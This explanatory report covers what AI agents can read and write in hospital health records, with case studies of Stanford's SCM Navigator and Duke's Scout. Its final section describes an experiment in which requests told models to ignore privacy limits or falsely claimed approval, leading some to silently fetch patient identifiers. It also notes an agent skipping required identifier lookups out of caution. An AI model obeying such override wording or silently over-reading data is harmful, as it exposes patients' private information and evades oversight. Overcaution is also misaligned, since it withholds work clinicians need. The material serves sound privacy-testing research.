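# What clinical AI agents may read and write: patient records, surgical plans and surgical schedules

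## What an AI agent can read, draft and change in a hospital's records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital system that holds patients' notes, results, orders and appointments. Staff both look things up in it and act on it, so an entry is often an instruction as well as a note. For example, the pharmacy dispenses from the medication orders, the laboratory takes blood when a doctor orders a test, and theatre nurses lay out instruments for the next operation on the list.

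An AI agent uses a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to call software tools and carry out a task in several steps. Hospitals are now connecting agents to their EHRs. In one common design, the agent can read the chart and draft text or proposals, while authorised staff make any changes to surgical plans and operating schedules. Judging such a design requires knowing what the agent can technically do in the record, which the words "read" and "write" describe only roughly.

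Suppose a 71-year-old woman is booked for a left hip replacement and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting and lowers her risk of a stroke. She has to stop taking it some days before the operation, or she may bleed dangerously. She should not stop much earlier, because her risk of a stroke is higher while she is off it. Her surgeon wants an agent to read her chart beforehand and prepare what the team needs.

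### How a tool call reaches the record

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop, which *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks into five steps: the system takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, gets a proposed action from the model, checks the proposal, and runs the tool call. Ordinary software runs the tool call, and the result feeds into the next round.

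*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests clinical AI agents in a simulated hospital record. A clinician gives a task in plain language to an orchestrator, a program that passes messages between the language model and the record server. In each of up to eight rounds, the model must produce a GET request, a POST request or a final answer. The orchestrator offers nine functions. Six search the record for patients, conditions, lab results, vital signs, medication orders and procedures, and three create entries for vital signs, medication orders and procedures.

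GET and POST are commands from HTTP, the protocol of the web. FHIR, the standard format and web interface through which software reads and writes health records, gives them a fixed meaning. HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, divides health data into resource types, such as Patient, Appointment and MedicationRequest (a medication order). Leaving out the server's address and the login details, a search for the hip patient's current medication orders looks like this:

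```
GET /MedicationRequest?patient=1001&status=active
```

The server returns the matching orders, and the chart stays as it was. An order for a blood test goes the other way:

```
POST /ServiceRequest
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "code": { "text": "Full blood count" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1001" }
}
```

If the server accepts the request, it stores a new order, gives it an identifier and returns "201 Created". FHIR has other commands for updating, patching and deleting existing entries. Moving an operation to another day would normally require an update.

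The command is only a rough guide to what a request does. FHIR also allows searches by POST, which some hospitals may prefer because search terms in a web address can leave patient data in server logs. Each server's operator chooses which interactions to offer and must publish them in a "capability statement". A read-only server can refuse every POST, as long as its GET searches work. Login, authorisation and auditing are handled in a security layer around the basic interface, so a FHIR connection does not by itself determine what an agent may do.

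The same model output can be a harmless proposal or a change to a patient's chart, depending entirely on the program that receives it. In *MedAgentBench*, Jiang and colleagues forwarded only GET requests to their server. When a model produced a POST request, their program checked that the data was well formed and reported success to the model, but sent nothing to the server. They did this for convenience, since resetting the server takes about 90 seconds.

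*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), another test environment, reports that working hospitals commonly provide access through such interfaces rather than direct queries to the database tables. Its main tools confine the agent to one patient at a time and sort the data as a clinician would, into notes, results, imaging, orders and so on. If these tools leave a gap, the agent can use a capped, read-only database query, which the benchmark logs separately.

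### Four kinds of authority

For deciding what an agent may do, it is more useful to separate four kinds of authority than two.

| Authority | What the agent might do for the hip patient | What differs in the EHR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Retrieve her medication orders, blood results and clinic letters | Nothing in the chart; the access log should show the retrieval |
| Generating text outside the record | Show the surgeon a summary in a separate window, with a suggested date for the last anticoagulant dose | Nothing, unless someone copies the text in |
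| Placing a draft or recommendation in the record | File a note for review, or an unsigned order to stop the anticoagulant | A new entry that colleagues can see, with no effect as an order until a clinician signs |
| Changing an entry that takes effect | Stop the anticoagulant, or move the operation | A live order or booking that staff and other software act on |

Strictly, a "read-only" agent has the authority in the top row and no other access to the record. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses the term this way. Its benchmark gives an agent 18 tools, of which nine are read-only, three write to the record, and the rest are for interviewing the patient and for control. *PhysicianBench* (2026) also separates reading from writing. Its GET tools fetch results, medicines and notes, and its POST tools create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

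People sometimes use "read-only" loosely for any agent that cannot sign an order or move a booking, which includes the first three rows of the table. This is understandable, because classifications of medical AI often go by who makes the decision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), for instance, puts answering queries, generating candidate findings and pre-filling report templates on one level, "assisted autonomy", because a clinician confirms every decision. That is a reasonable way to rank autonomy, but whoever configures the connection also needs to know that pre-filling a template inside the record requires write access and answering in a chat window does not.

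AI documentation tools differ in what they can change in a patient's record. A hospital network uses the note-drafting model in *CLR-voyance* (2026) to produce text that clinicians accept or edit before they save it to the hospital's system, so in principle the model needs no write access. Hyperscribe, a product of the EHR company Canvas Medical, records and transcribes a consultation. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), it then converts the conversation into structured commands. "Diagnose" adds a condition to the patient's problem list, and "Prescribe" creates a medication order. Anyone approving such a tool has to ask when those entries take effect and whose action triggers this.

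An agent without write access can still cause harm. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out that an agent can influence decisions without placing orders, and it recommends that evaluators count omissions and fabrications and measure how drafts affect the clinician's final decision. If a summary of the hip patient's chart leaves out the anticoagulant, the surgeon may not think to ask about it. Putting that summary into the record makes the mistake last longer and reach more people, such as a pharmacist or night nurse who did not see how the summary was produced. One participant in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) expected "terrible mistakes" if AI-written patient histories went straight into permanent records unchecked. This is one person's forecast, not a measured rate, but it is easy to see how a wrong history could lead to the wrong treatment.

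An agent that only reads records can still compromise patients' privacy. Xu's ranking of read-only queries as low-risk and writes as high-risk is right about damage to the record but leaves out this risk. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that connectors to health records typically open up more than a single task needs. It argues for a check before retrieval, because by the time results are filtered, the agent has already seen the data.

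The difference between a draft and a live change matters most clinically, yet in software it can be very small. Replacing the word "active" with "draft" in the blood-test order above marks it as a draft, but whether the laboratory ignores it depends on how the hospital has set up its systems. Jiang and colleagues imagine both an agent that queues antibiotics for a physician to sign and one that schedules follow-up visits autonomously. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical. They write that in current applications, agents gather information and do preparatory work, while people make the final decisions.

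### Surgical plans and surgical schedules

A surgical plan records the procedure, side, approach, implants and anaesthesia chosen for an operation, and the orders that go with them. For the example patient, the plan covers a left hip replacement, the surgeon's route to the joint, the type and probable size of the implant, a spinal or general anaesthetic, and orders for blood tests, antibiotics and the last dose of the anticoagulant.

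Hospitals seldom keep a whole surgical plan in one place. The surgeon's clinic note, the booking request, the consent form, the anaesthetic assessment and the order list each hold part of it, and the implant measurements may be in separate imaging software. No single write permission therefore covers the whole plan. An agent that can alter medication orders can change part of a patient's surgical plan even if it has no access to the booking.

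The surgical schedule records which patient is operated on, when, in which room, and with which staff and equipment. It is usually stored in a theatre module of the EHR or in a separate theatre system that exchanges data with it. *By Interface Type*, a list of connections published by Epic, a large American EHR vendor, includes FHIR calls to read and search "Scheduled Surgeries". Some vendors' interfaces rule out certain changes. athenahealth's *Athena Schedule Profile* (2022) lets outside software read and search schedules in its athenaPractice product but not create or update them. In that profile, a "schedule" is a container for bookable time slots, not a list of operations.

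Besides FHIR, hospitals also exchange data in an older message format, HL7 version 2. According to Epic's *Scheduling* page, these messages carry appointments, procedures and surgical cases, so blocking FHIR writes may not close every path to a hospital's schedule.

Responsibilities vary between hospitals, but usually the surgeon decides on the procedure, side, approach and implants, and the anaesthetist decides on the anaesthetic. Together, often with a pre-operative clinic, they decide when the patient stops taking anticoagulants. Booking staff usually enter the operation in the schedule, and on the day a theatre manager or senior nurse may reorder the list after speaking to the surgeons. The plan and the schedule depend on each other. If someone brings a hip replacement forward by two days, the planned date of the last anticoagulant dose will be wrong until someone corrects it too.

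### Least privilege, separation of privilege and roles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for granting permissions, and two matter particularly here.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to check. An agent that summarises the hip patient's chart needs to read the relevant parts of her record while it does so. It does not need permission to read other patients' charts or to move her operation.

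Separation of privilege means that an action requires two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, and so does a medical order that an agent can draft but only a clinician can sign. The protection disappears if the agent also has the clinician's signing permission, and it is weak if the clinician signs without reading the order.

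Hospitals usually manage permissions by job. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed a general model for this, called role-based access control, for civilian organisations whose needs differed from the military's. An administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles, and people receive permissions only through their roles. *Aspects of Security Policies* gives hospital examples. A doctor may enter a diagnosis, prescribe, and add an entry to the record of treatments. Adding an entry is a separate permission from modifying the record. A pharmacist may dispense drugs but not prescribe them.

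Having the right role is necessary for access but may not be enough. In an example from NIST, the American standards agency, Dr. X must be a doctor and also Patient Y's attending doctor to open that patient's chart. The 1992 model leaves room for such conditions because it grants access "only if" the role fits, which doesn't guarantee access to everyone in that role.

A surgeon's permissions are only an upper limit for an agent that works for the surgeon. They cover every task in the surgeon's job, including many that the agent doesn't do. The hospital also granted them because of the surgeon's training, licence and responsibility for particular patients, none of which the agent has. Giving the agent the same permissions would at least keep it from opening charts that the surgeon could not. It is also technically easy. HL7 notes that a system can tie a FHIR connection to a particular clinician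 through OAuth, a standard login method for outside software.

Saltzer and Schroeder call it "propagation" when someone who has access authorises someone else. Treating this as a separate act makes it clear that somebody has to decide whether to allow it. They also define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and the unit of accountability. If the agent works under the surgeon's identity, the two become one principal, and an access log that records only that identity cannot show which of them opened a chart or changed an order.

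Role-based access control already allows a hospital to limit an agent's access more tightly. As NIST explains, a session can activate just some of a user's roles. A hospital can also give the agent its own identity with a narrower role. Scopes (machine-readable statements of what software may do with which data) and approval gates (checks outside the agent on each proposed action) can then enforce the limits. For the hip replacement, such a role might let the agent read this patient's medication orders and file an unsigned proposal about the anticoagulant. The surgeon would keep the right to sign it, and the booking staff the right to move the operation.

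## A Stanford agent that reads surgical charts and writes only a recommendation

Stanford Health Care in California has used SCM Navigator, a tool with a similarly narrow role, since September 2025. It reads the charts of patients due for surgery the next day and recommends which patients should have a hospitalist (a physician who specialises in hospital inpatients) as well as a surgeon. It files each recommendation in the patient's record, and a hospitalist decides what to do about it. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool was built and how it performed up to February 2026.

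In surgical co-management (SCM), the surgical team and a hospitalist look after the patient together, with the hospitalist managing chronic conditions such as diabetes and any medical complications. At Stanford's Palo Alto campus, hospitalists co-manage neurosurgery, orthopaedic, and ear, nose and throat patients on ordinary wards, but not in intensive care. Staff must first identify which patients need co-management, which in many hospitals means reading charts by hand.

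### From the chart to a recommendation

Take the 71-year-old woman awaiting a hip replacement, and suppose she takes her anticoagulant because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The day before her operation, her case would go through five steps:

1. A program fetches her pre-operative anaesthesia evaluation, her list of active medications and the scheduling details of her case. The scheduling details alone can produce a "Negative". This happens with day surgery that has no planned overnight stay, operations outside the main hospital, and patients of the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, an outside physician group.
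2. The program puts the evaluation and the medication list into a prompt with a fixed rubric. Any one of ten criteria earns an "Affirmative", including a past stroke, heart failure, diabetes, hypertension, dementia and serious arrhythmias. Four weaker criteria earn a "Maybe", and everyone else gets a "Negative". The language model must name the criterion and quote the supporting words from the note. Atrial fibrillation is a serious arrhythmia, so the hip patient should get an "Affirmative".
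3. A second call to the model sorts this answer into two fields, a label and an explanation. If this step fails, the label defaults to "Maybe", so the patient still comes up for review.
4. The program writes both fields into her Epic chart. Hospitalists see them in a list of the next day's elective cases.
5. A hospitalist compares the recommendation with the chart and answers "Yes" (expects to co-manage her) or "No". A "No" brings up an optional comment box.

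Wang and colleagues describe the tool as writing only the label and the explanation. It does not request a consultation, change the surgical plan or schedule, or advise when the hip patient should stop her anticoagulant. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that even among candidates whom physicians had confirmed, the co-management service saw only half.

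The tool needs some write access to file a recommendation, but Wang and colleagues do not say which permissions its Epic account holds. If that account could also create orders, only the tool's code would stop it from doing so, and a bug or a later update could remove that limit.

### Why the model does not choose its own steps

In SCM Navigator, ordinary code fetches the same documents, calls the model twice and files the result, in the same order for every patient. The model never proposes the next action, as it would in an agent loop. Wang and colleagues call this an "agentic workflow" and contrast it with autonomous agents that direct their own steps. They chose predefined code paths to make the tool more predictable, easier to audit and more reliable. The tool also costs less to run and varies less from one case to the next.

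The design also improves security. Without a search tool, the model can't open another patient's chart, even if a note contains instructions to do so. A misleading sentence in the anaesthesia evaluation could still cause a wrong label, but not a medication order.

The drawback is that SCM Navigator can't search for more records when its documents are incomplete. If the anaesthesia evaluation leaves out a heart condition, the tool does not check the cardiology letters. An agent that chose its own searches might find the missing diagnosis, but it would need access to more of the chart. The Stanford team did not build such an agent for comparison, so the choice of design rests on engineering judgement.

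### A test on 232 past cases

The team first tested the tool on 232 operations from December 2024 to April 2025. Two attending physicians and a medical student, all among the paper's authors, reviewed each chart together and agreed on the correct label. The team compared these labels with the tool's output and with what Stanford's hospitalists had decided at the time.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, the model that Stanford later deployed, the tool's decision on whether to flag a patient matched the reviewers' in 96% of cases. The hospitalists' decisions matched the reviewers' in 75%. The hospitalists picked no ineligible patients, but they found only 55% of the eligible ones, while o3-mini found 91%. In the same workflow, GPT-4o-mini found only 23%. Three other OpenAI models were nearly as accurate as o3-mini, and the team chose o3-mini partly for its speed, cost and availability.

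This comparison probably makes the tool look better than it is. The team refined its prompts during this phase, calls the 232 cases its development dataset, and reports no separate set of unseen cases. In addition, the reviewers were judging eligibility, whereas a hospitalist on a busy day may have deliberately passed over some eligible patients.

### Five months in use

Between 22 September 2025 and February 2026, SCM Navigator labelled 6,193 cases. Fourteen of the 16 hospitalists in the service took part. The counts that Wang and colleagues report give this picture:

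| Label | All cases | Cases a physician answered | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 163 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 40 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 571 |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 | 774 |

The tool flagged 1,582 of 6,193 patients, counting "Affirmative" and "Maybe" together. Wang and colleagues report this as 23% of all cases in their abstract and 26% in their results. The correct figure is 26% (25.5% before rounding). The 23% figure covers only the 1,429 "Affirmative" cases.

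Sensitivity is the share of suitable patients whom the tool flagged. Physicians answered "Yes" for 303 patients, and the tool had flagged 284 of them, which gives 0.94. Specificity is the share of unsuitable patients whom it left alone: 571 of 774, or 0.74. (In their discussion, the authors give a specificity of 78%, which leaves out the 40 "Maybe" patients whom physicians turned down.)

Physicians declined 203 flagged patients. The most common reason, in 76 cases, was that the patient met a criterion but was not ill enough to need a hospitalist. Another 52 were declined because co-management does not cover their level of care or hospital service. The team had not built these exclusions into the tool.

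The rubric may account for some of the unnecessary flags. Hypertension alone is enough for an "Affirmative". Well-controlled hypertension is listed as a "Maybe" criterion, but the "Maybe" criteria apply only to patients who meet none of the "Affirmative" ones. Read literally, the prompt therefore classifies every patient with well-controlled hypertension as "Affirmative".

Some of the 203 flags were right, though. The team reviewed 15 patients whom a physician had declined as not complex enough but whom the hospitalists later saw. In six cases, the physician had overlooked a qualifying condition. Of 15 similar patients whom the hospitalists never saw, six clearly met the criteria.

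A missed patient is the more worrying kind of error, so the team reviewed all 19 charts in which the tool had returned "Negative" and the physician had answered "Yes":

- Seven patients had a problem that the criteria did not cover, such as active substance use.
- Three were patients of the outside physician group. The tool had labelled them correctly, and the physician may not have noticed.
- Three "Yes" answers had no basis in the known criteria and may have been misclicks.
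- Two patients had a missing or incomplete anaesthesia evaluation.
- Two developed medical complications that the tool could not have foreseen.
- In two cases the model was at fault, because the evaluation clearly documented a qualifying condition.

So the written criteria caused more misses than the model's reading of the charts did. The criteria may have other gaps. Wang and colleagues list chronic kidney disease and dialysis among the tool's criteria, but neither appears in the prompt in their appendix. Such gaps are fairly easy to close once someone notices them, since a physician can read and correct the rubric.

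### How much the physicians' answers prove

Physicians recorded an answer for only 17% of cases, and did so much more often for an "Affirmative" (30%) than for a "Negative" (13%). This may make the tool look better at finding patients than it is, because most of its possible misses are among the 4,021 "Negative" cases that no physician answered.

Physicians answered "Yes" for about 3% of the "Negative" cases they assessed. If the same rate held for all 4,611 "Negative" cases, the tool would have missed about 150 patients. Scaling up the other two labels in the same way gives a corrected sensitivity of about 0.86 instead of 0.94, and a specificity of about 0.87 instead of 0.74. These are rough estimates. They assume that the answered cases were typical of their label, which is doubtful because physicians chose which cases to answer, and the keenest may have answered the most.

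The hospitalists' answers are also a weak reference standard. In the test on past cases, their decisions had missed nearly half of the eligible patients. During the deployment they could see the tool's label before they answered, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a hospitalist agreed with a wrong "Negative", the study counted a missed patient as a success. It would have been better to have physicians review a random sample of "Negative" charts without seeing the labels.

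Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in six months of use, but their methods section includes no procedure for finding such events. They did not measure complications, length of stay or the hospitalists' time, and leave these to future studies.

The study also didn't include an agent that acts alone for comparison, so it can't show that the physician's decision made care safer. The table gives some idea of what would happen without that decision. If the tool had requested a consultation for every patient it flagged, 203 of the 487 requests with a recorded answer would have been for patients the hospitalists did not expect to co-manage. An unnecessary consultation mostly wastes a physician's time, and a hospital might accept that in return for missing fewer patients. The paper predicts that such tools could eventually automate this kind of work. The same error rate would be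 unacceptable, though, if the tool were stopping anticoagulants.

### Wider access: ChatEHR and Scout

SCM Navigator runs on ChatEHR, Stanford's platform for connecting language models to patient records. The platform also has a chat window inside Epic, where staff can ask questions about a patient. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. Duke University's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which answers questions about one patient's record and links to the sources. Users can ask both tools almost anything, so a fixed rubric can't constrain either tool.

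The ChatEHR window picks up the user's login and the patient whose chart is open, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). All calls to language models pass through a single gateway that handles authorisation and logging. Staff must watch a training video before they get access.

Scout confines each task to one patient's chart and keeps no memory between tasks. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026 and required each user to complete a course of about 11 minutes first. The expansion covered physicians and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners, but not registered nurses, some of whom already had access through earlier trials.

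Before this launch, Duke's security testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. They found that an early standalone version of Scout relied on Epic to decide who could open which record and did not enforce this itself. Duke fixed this before the wider release.

Scout's model has more freedom than SCM Navigator's. It plans its own search through notes, lab results and other data, and decides which tools to use, but its output is only text on a screen. Each claim links to an "evidence card" showing the passage or data point that supports it.

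In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), 20 staff members completed chart-review tasks with and without Scout. Average time per case fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes with Scout, and blinded physicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness and relevance were no worse, within a margin set beforehand. Participants were told to verify their answers, so the trial gives little evidence of how often busy clinicians open the evidence cards.

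ChatEHR's chat window had no such links when Stanford introduced it. Armitage (2025) listed source citations among the features in development, and Shah and colleagues still described them as planned in early 2026. Shah and colleagues estimated that an average summary contained 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. A language model produced these counts, which may be too high. When Gao and colleagues manually checked claims that a similar automated judge had marked as errors in Scout's output, they found that the chart supported most of them.

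Published descriptions of Scout and the ChatEHR window mention no direct changes to orders or bookings, but clinicians can still copy text from either tool into the record. About 14% of Scout tasks asked for a clinical document or note. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that Scout sometimes misread written dose instructions and added up the doses incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues note that the results looked plausible and only reviewers familiar with clinical documentation could spot the mistake. The testers caught it before any of these summaries entered a patient's chart. Duke then instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses.

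**Approving new uses.** At Stanford, a fixed automation such as SCM Navigator goes through a formal assessment of its risk, usefulness and fairness. For each automation, Shah and colleagues build a test set of real charts with clinician-checked answers, and run it again whenever the underlying model changes. They can't build a test set for every question someone might type into the chat window, so they approved the window as a whole and analyse its logs for common tasks and errors.

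Duke lets any Scout user write a prompt and save it for reuse as a "SmartTask". The evidence that Duke requires depends on how many people will use it:

| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user must check every output | The user |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patient cases | Local team |
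| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including for safety, plus teaching material | Local team with central review |
| Duke Approved | All eligible staff for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits | Central governance |

By August 2026, users had saved 752 SmartTasks, and two of those tasks had completed the final stage. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* adds a stopping rule. If a reviewer finds "potential serious harm" in a single run, the task should not spread further, however well it scored otherwise, until someone has found and fixed the cause.

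Small trials can easily miss such a problem. A fault that affects one patient in 20 has a 77% chance of not appearing in five cases, and a 21% chance of not appearing in 30. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The stages also depend more on how many people use a prompt than on how dangerous the task is. A surgeon could save a prompt asking when each patient should stop taking an anticoagulant and use it without further evidence if no one else used it. The only safeguard would be the surgeon's own check of each answer.

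## An experiment on agents that read more of the record than they need

Duke's Scout stays within one patient's chart, but its model chooses which parts of that chart to read. To work out when the hip patient should stop her anticoagulant, an agent needs her medication orders, her kidney function and perhaps a letter from her cardiologist, but not her home address, her passport number or the notes of a psychiatrist she saw 20 years ago. If it fetches them anyway, the surgeon is unlikely to notice, because reading them doesn't change her chart and may not visibly change the answer.

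The excess data can still do harm later, because it stays in the text that the model works from and may surface in a draft, a message or the reply to a later question. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe such data in *PrivacyPeek* as "one careless action or one attack away from an outright leak".

### The minimum necessary standard

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, sets a "minimum necessary" standard for protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be linked to a person. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), a hospital must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires.

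The standard has a large exemption for treatment. The exemption applies when a health care provider requests information to treat a patient, or when someone discloses information to a provider for that purpose. If the hip patient's surgeon asks an outside cardiologist for the patient's records, the cardiologist doesn't have to work out which pages the surgeon needs. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the department, recommended keeping the exemption unchanged. There is a good case for the exemption, since clinicians often can't tell which part of a patient's history matters until they have read it.

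A hospital applies the standard mainly by role. It must set out which groups of staff need access, to what kinds of information, and under what conditions. It may give the doctors and nurses who treat a patient the whole record, as long as its policies explicitly allow and justify this. It does not have to review each use. HHS last revised this guidance in 2003 and wrote it with people in mind, so how it applies to an agent working for a surgeon is a matter of interpretation.

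*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) proposes that hospitals may impose a stricter rule on agents and check, before every tool call, whether the task needs that information. The paper states that this is not a legal test. Few nurses could work under such a rule, but software can apply it to every call. An agent under this rule may read too little, and Xu points out that omitting an allergy or a contraindication can do more harm than writing a wrong sentence.

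### Planting markers in patients' identifiers

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents fetch patients' identifiers for tasks that can be done without them. They generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the names, addresses, record numbers and other identifiers with invented values in the same format, which served as markers. An agent could get these markers from only one tool, so a marker in the final answer proved that the agent had called that tool and disclosed data from it.

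The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third, the "PHI tool", returned ten kinds of identifier at once, including the patient's name, date of birth, address and passport number. Its description included a warning that the tool was restricted and a list of its intended purposes.

Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four needed them, for example to look up a record number or confirm a date of birth.

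The researchers varied the model's standing instructions. At one extreme, the instructions told it to gather everything with every tool. A second version contained no privacy policy, and a third had one sentence telling the model to access identifiers only when strictly necessary. The strictest version was an institutional policy modelled on the HIPAA standard.

They also worded each request in up to seven ways. One was a plain request, and the others each added a claim that the user was a senior auditor, a demand for output in FHIR format, a claim of emergency, an order to ignore privacy limits, an order to pull up the full chart first, or an unsupported claim that someone had already approved every tool call.

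One full pass through these combinations took 22,000 trials. Three models went through five passes with differently phrased requests and two models went through one, for a total of 374,000 trials. In each trial, the model first decided which tools to call, then wrote its answer from the results, with no further calls allowed.

The two most important measures use only the tasks that need no identifiers. The *tool invocation rate* is the share of trials in which the agent called the PHI tool. The *silent access rate* is the share in which it called the tool but no marker appeared in its answer.

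Suppose an agent completes 200 such trials and calls the PHI tool in 40 of them. Markers appear in 16 of those 40 answers. The tool invocation rate is 40/200, or 20%, and the silent access rate is 24/200, or 12%. Someone who checked only the answers would find 16 of the 40 unnecessary calls and miss the other 24 (60%).

### Results by model

Leaving out the instruction to gather everything, the results for the original phrasing were as follows:

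| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls, even when instructed to gather everything. GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls in 20.9% of the trials with that instruction, almost always silently, but made none under either written policy.

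These results are weak evidence for ranking the models. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only once each because of cost, and the five models did not have the same reasoning settings. They call the differences between models descriptive. The results do show that giving a model the tool doesn't inevitably lead to unnecessary access.

The averages also depend heavily on how users worded their requests. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS called the PHI tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, and in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed approval. Plain requests would probably make up a far larger share of everyday hospital use than they did of this experiment, so overall rates there would be lower than those in the table.

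The other wordings could be used in attacks, but they could also appear in ordinary requests. A rushed clinician might well ask for the full chart first, and a request template might include a statement that the hospital has approved every tool.

### What written policies changed

Stricter instructions reduced tool use. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS had tool invocation rates of 13.8% to 96.9% when told to gather everything, and 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy. With a plain request, one sentence of policy reduced silent access to zero in all three.

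The silent access that remained under the strictest policy came entirely from requests designed to override that policy. For Qwen, the false claim of approval accounted for 191 of 216 cases. For GPT-OSS, the order to ignore privacy limits accounted for 38 of 39. A written policy and a user's claim both reach the model as text, and the model cannot check whether anyone gave approval.

Reading the answers would have missed many of these cases. Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' unnecessary calls left no marker in the answer. The hospital would need to check the tool calls themselves, which is one reason access logs matter.

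The extra data did not clearly improve the answers either. On a four-point scale of completeness, answers written after an unnecessary call averaged 0.002 to 0.137 points lower than the others. A language model assigned the scores, and they agreed only moderately well with a second model's, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

Policies can also make an agent too cautious. With the one-sentence policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the PHI calls that its tasks required. If two patients on a surgical list have the same name, an agent that avoids dates of birth and record numbers might attach its anticoagulant advice to the wrong one. A hospital that tests only for excess access would miss this problem.

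### Checking each call before it runs

Lee and colleagues then tried three approval gates on 5,188 PHI calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary.

| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judges its own calls | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judges DeepSeek's calls | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
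| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.7% of these trials. The rate fell to about 0.02% when DeepSeek checked itself, and to zero with each of the other two gates.

These figures are an upper bound on how well such gates would work elsewhere. The researchers labelled each task by whether it required identifiers, and they gave both model-based gates the criterion they had used to label the tasks. The fixed rule looked up each task's label, so it could not make a mistake. In a hospital, somebody would have to write the criterion first, and a request such as "get her ready for Thursday" could involve several tasks with different requirements.

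The test was also fairly easy. All 12 unnecessary calls that DeepSeek let through followed an order to ignore privacy limits, and the gate had access to that order. The researchers did not test whether an agent would retry a blocked call or find a way around the gate. They checked for wrongly blocked calls only with plain and urgent requests.

A hospital that knows the task in advance may not need a model to judge each call, because it can leave the PHI tool out of the agent's toolset. Lee and colleagues recommend this for clinical tasks that don't require identifiers. Stanford's SCM Navigator similarly uses a fixed set of documents.

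### From synthetic records to real charts

Real charts do not separate identifiers from clinical information so neatly. A cardiology letter usually has the patient's name, date of birth and address at the top, so an agent would receive them along with the diagnosis even if a separate identity tool were blocked. The experimental tools also answered every request immediately, whereas a hospital's systems would refuse some requests and fail on others.

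The experiment's measure of excess access is also narrower than a hospital would want. It counts only identifiers, so an agent could read the hip patient's entire psychiatric history without affecting either rate. The researchers decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to confirm their choices.

*PrivacyPeek* covers more kinds of excess data, such as old records, unrelated files and details that reveal something sensitive. Zhang and colleagues gave ten agents 1,182 tasks from 16 fields, including health care, and defined in advance the minimum data each task required. Nobody pressured the agents to read more, but they still fetched data beyond the minimum in 6.8% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

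In one hospital example, the task required two laboratory values, glucose and long-term blood sugar. The agent could use the same tool to request only those two fields or the whole record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. This may help explain why agents read more than they needed much more often here than with plain requests in the silent access study, where identifiers were behind a separate tool with a warning.

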